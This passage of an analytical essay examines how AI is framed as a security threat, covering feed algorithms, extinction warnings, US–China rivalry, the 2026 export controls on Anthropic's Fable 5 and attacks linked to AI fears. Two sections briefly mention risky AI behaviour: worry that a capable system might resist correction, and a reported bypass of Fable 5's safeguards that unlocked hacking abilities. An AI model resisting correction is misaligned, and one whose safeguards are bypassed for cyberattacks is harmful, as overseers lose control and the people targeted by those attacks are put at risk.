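Even where algorithms do harm, the cause may have little to do with security. Metzler and Garcia note that companies usually choose what their algorithms optimise in order to maximise profits, as the history of Facebook's feed illustrates. Facebook first rewarded clicks, likes, comments and time on the site, and publishers responded with clickbait. In 2015 it switched to the time people spent reading or watching, and users became more passive. It then promoted posts that drew comments and emotional reactions, and the posts with the most comments turned out to be those that made people angriest. In 2018 an angry reaction counted five times as much as a like, but after complaints Facebook had reduced its weight to zero by 2020.

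At each step the company was reacting to its users. A controlled experiment also supports the mechanism. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content.

Profit does not explain everything, however. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the less divisive rankings slightly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X by about 20 seconds a day. If that result also holds for phones, X could make its feed less polarising without losing business, and something other than profit must explain why it has not. Gauthier and colleagues mention the preferences of a platform's owner as one influence on what its algorithm promotes, but that is not securitisation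 either.

The best reply on Burton's behalf is that governments' treatment of jihadist terrorism as an emergency seems to have shaped both what recommender systems spread and what language models learn from. That would be an effect of securitisation on commercial AI systems that no security agency built. None of the 30 texts that Mattheis read was jihadist, and Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that this may be because governments list jihadist groups as banned organisations and technology companies comply by removing their material. Kunst and colleagues also report that strict automated detection keeps much jihadist content out of mainstream recommendations, while far-right groups get past the filters with irony and memes.

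But the threat in this case was terrorism, not AI, and the effect was to keep extremist material out. Burton could say that the harm comes from the material the lists fail to exclude, since nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing. The obvious remedy would then be to treat more groups as security threats, which is the opposite of what he recommends.

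## Does presenting AI as a security or extinction threat do harm?

Burton warned about the politics of fear five months after the idea that worried him, that AI could cause human extinction, had reached the front pages. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

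Many people who call AI an extinction threat say they do so because they believe it is one. A system more capable than its makers might pursue goals they never intended and resist correction, and nobody has a reliable way to rule this out. They also think cooperation depends on saying so, because a government is unlikely to accept limits on a valuable technology unless it believes its rivals face the same danger. Chinese and Western scientists have made this case together at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which issued statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. The Beijing statement, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells quote, warned of a possible catastrophe within our lifetimes, but added that research and prudent international governance could deal with most of the risk.

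Burton worries about what governments will do with such a warning. He could be right about that even if the scientists are right about AI, because a real danger gives governments a better pretext than an imaginary one. But if the danger is real, leaving fear out of the discussion also does harm, which Burton does not estimate in his published summaries.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the 2023 statement as threat-based macrosecuritisation, meaning it casts AI as a direct danger to humanity and calls for exceptional action. That seems too strong, because the statement proposes no measures. It does compare AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but governments deal with those partly through vaccination and treaties. The Dialogues do propose measures, mostly regulation, so the same study places them on the risk-based side.

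### National rivalry and the survival of humanity

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI investment firm, also expects AI to become enormously powerful, but he wants the United States to build it first. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that AI could surpass human abilities within years and give whoever controls it a decisive military advantage. In his account, the referent object is the free world, and the danger is that China's government will win the race, perhaps by stealing the work of poorly guarded American laboratories. He expects the American government to take charge of the project, and argues that a comfortable lead would leave time to make the technology safe. He thinks rivals would be more willing to accept an agreement once they saw that they had lost.

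Anyone who hopes for cooperation has to explain why a government would not reason this way. Nathan Alexander Sears argues in the doctoral thesis *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023) that governments usually have reasoned this way. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise the thesis, great powers may reach a consensus when the prevailing story is about humanity, but when it is about the nation, rivalry leads them to put their own power ahead of everyone's survival. Sears considers this the main reason past attempts at macrosecuritisation failed.

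Governments can agree that a technology is dangerous and still race to build it, as the early history of the atomic bomb shows. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each plan would have left one side exposed for a while, and neither side would accept that. The same could happen with advanced AI if each government considered the other's AI a more urgent problem than the danger to humanity.

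Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reply that national measures can protect everyone, even when a government adopts them for selfish reasons. A country that fears a biological attack may require AI developers to limit their models' abilities in biology, or require tighter screening of synthetic DNA orders, and this makes its neighbours safer too. A government that forces companies to guard their models against Chinese spies also makes it harder for terrorists to steal them. They cite biological weapons, which they say states gave up for national security reasons before negotiating a treaty to ban them.

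The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. American restraint probably made the world safer than an open race would have, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop.

The reply works best for measures that a country would want whatever its rivals did, such as locking up dangerous models. It does not work for Aschenbrenner's main proposal, because a faster American project gives China a reason to hurry. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept this, and mention that a country about to lose the race might attack its rival's data centres.

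### Threats and risks in American documents

They themselves prefer risk-based regulation, and they base this partly on a study of how Americans talk about AI. They collected 25 speech acts from government bodies, scientific organisations and experts, and the press (represented by CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary", "regulation" and "militarization", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

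The clearest contrast is between the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe AI. Militarisation made up 10.67% of the codings in the commission's report and 1.60% of those in the order. Regulation made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. The researchers also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report.

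Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes mainly from each institution's purpose, since a security commission will look for enemies. They also consider whether it depends on who is president, because most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-based ones are more common under Biden, but they call this inconclusive. Comparing the two texts cannot show which explanation is right, because they come from institutions with different purposes and were written under different presidents.

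Counting words also reveals little about the powers a government uses. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reasonably compare this to the ordinary rules for medicines and aircraft. But the order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The document with the calmer vocabulary therefore relied on a security power.

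However, the study's argument for risk-based regulation does not depend on the counts. Threat talk concentrates money and authority on one danger and lets officials bypass normal procedures. In 2024, for example, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human abilities. Risk management is slower and easier to combine with international agreements, and over time it could become ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells admit that risk management can also make people feel permanently insecure.

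They also concede that securitisation would probably have to come before any system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI model above some level of ability. This concession matters more to anyone who fears extinction. Whether risk-based regulation is enough therefore depends on how strict the controls need to be. Someone who thinks reporting rules and safety tests will do has little reason to talk about survival, but people who think governments must be able to stop a project may see no other way to get them that power.

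### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government stopped an AI product. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models and stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a more capable model, Mythos 5, to a limited group. Three days later the Commerce Department nevertheless barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer.

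The Trump administration, acting through the Commerce Department, was the securitising actor. The referent object was national security, and the threat was that someone would use the models for cyberattacks. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), officials said experts at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. The officials accused Anthropic of dismissing their concerns, but a source close to the company denied this.

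The extraordinary measure was an export control, which governments normally use to keep weapons and sensitive equipment from leaving the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this was a strange fit. Chatbot users receive answers but never see the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and the Commerce Department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied its order to foreigners from every country.

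The audience is the hardest element to identify. The order came in a confidential letter, which the press published four days later, so the administration had not asked the public or Congress to accept anything. The reaction was largely hostile, and Combs (2026) described swift opposition in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*. The order was still a securitisation under Wæver's 1995 definition, because the state declared a security problem, but under definitions that require a community to accept the claim, it was emergency action without a successful securitising move.

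In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the June executive order to that announcement. On this reading, the company helped convince the government that such models were dangerous, and then could not control the government's response. Wæver objected that security talk hands the problem to the state, and this is a good example.

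Whether the order was an abuse depends partly on facts that the government has not made public. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If that is right, withdrawing one company's models removed very little danger. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the administration could have answered with evidence and instead responded mostly through unnamed officials.

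A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was not really frightened and wanted to punish a company it had been feuding with. The treatment of OpenAI counts somewhat against this. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it had no comparable feud with the administration. In addition, the controls on Anthropic ended on 30 June after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

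By Floyd's test, an emergency measure is justified only if the threat was real and less harmful measures would not have worked as well. It is still unclear whether the threat was real. The Center for American Progress, a think tank very critical of Trump, concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The order does worse on the second condition, because negotiated commitments ended the episode, and the government could have sought them before cutting off every foreign user. On the public evidence, the order was not justified as an emergency measure, though it has not been proven to be an abuse.

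It did leave the executive with more power. The Center for American Progress argues that companies now treat a voluntary scheme as compulsory because they saw what happened to Anthropic, and that a president could secretly favour a friendly company or political party. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August without publishing it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that by October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

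Burton warned in 2023 that governments might use fear of AI to gain power, and this case is closer to what he described than any of his own examples. However, the officials spoke of hackers and national security, and did not need to mention human extinction.

A separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon fits Burton's argument about war and surveillance better. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), it began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Here the supposed danger was a supplier's influence over AI that the state wanted to use freely.

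Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), reports that a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Even so, judges could examine the government's reasons, a check that emergency politics is supposed to bypass.

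### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often make a different complaint, that people who worry about a future catastrophe will stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). In three online survey experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks concerned them.

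The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that when the public worries more about one risk, it worries less about others, at least after reading a few headlines.

Governments do have limited parliamentary time and a limited number of inspectors. A minister who spends a year on a treaty about superhuman AI may not get round to predictive policing, and a survey of the public would not show that. Burton's objection is mainly about governments, so the experiments don't test much of it. Testing it would require comparing what legislatures and regulators worked on before and after the warnings of 2023.

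### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set an outer gate alight. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), authorities said he had written about AI's risk to humanity and had come to the city intending to kill Altman. Investigators said he had also predicted online that competition between AI developers would probably wipe out humanity.

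He pleaded not guilty in state court in May to attempted murder, attempted arson and other charges. He also faces federal charges over the weapon and the attempted destruction of property, and Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports that the federal prosecutor was treating the attack as domestic terrorism. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

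If the allegations are true, this is political violence connected with AI, but it arose differently from the violence Burton describes. In his argument, people design and use AI in ways that divide a society, and some of those affected turn violent. The accused in San Francisco allegedly feared what AI would become. Such a fear could lead to an attack even in a country with no recommender systems or predictive policing, and fixing those systems would not prevent it.

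Veilleux-Lepage's theory of how AI produces grievances covers both people who have lost a job or a benefits claim to a machine and people who believe that AI threatens civilisation and that existing institutions cannot stop it. He expects some of the danger to come from researchers in the industry who feel morally injured by what they have helped to build. In his account, violence becomes more likely when people see a tangible harm and think they have no legitimate means of redress left.

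Fear of extinction is not the only motive for attacks of this kind. Four days before the San Francisco attack, somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had supported a local data centre. A note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". People often object to data centres because of electricity, water and noise, and those objections don't depend on believing that AI could become superhuman.

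The scientists who signed the extinction statement asked governments to act. Their warning was not a call to violence, and they are no more to blame for an attack by someone who heard it than a doctor who announces an epidemic is for a patient who attacks the hospital. But as Wæver noticed, the language of survival suggests that ordinary limits no longer apply, and a listener may apply this to himself instead of to the state. People who issue such warnings can reduce this risk by saying which lawful measures would help, and by pointing out that killing an executive would not stop the work because the company would appoint another one.

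Having the police treat the belief itself as a warning sign would be a much worse idea. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 million people think AI may well destroy humanity and that ten of them will attack someone. A screening method that caught all ten and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would produce about 200,000 innocent suspects, or 20,000 for every attacker. No real method is nearly that accurate. Counterterrorism officers call this the base-rate problem, and it applies to any common belief that very few people act on.

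Veilleux-Lepage adds that it would probably backfire for a government to treat critics of AI as a security threat. Many of their complaints are legitimate, and such treatment would confirm their suspicion that nobody in authority will listen, which he thinks is one of the conditions that lead to violence.
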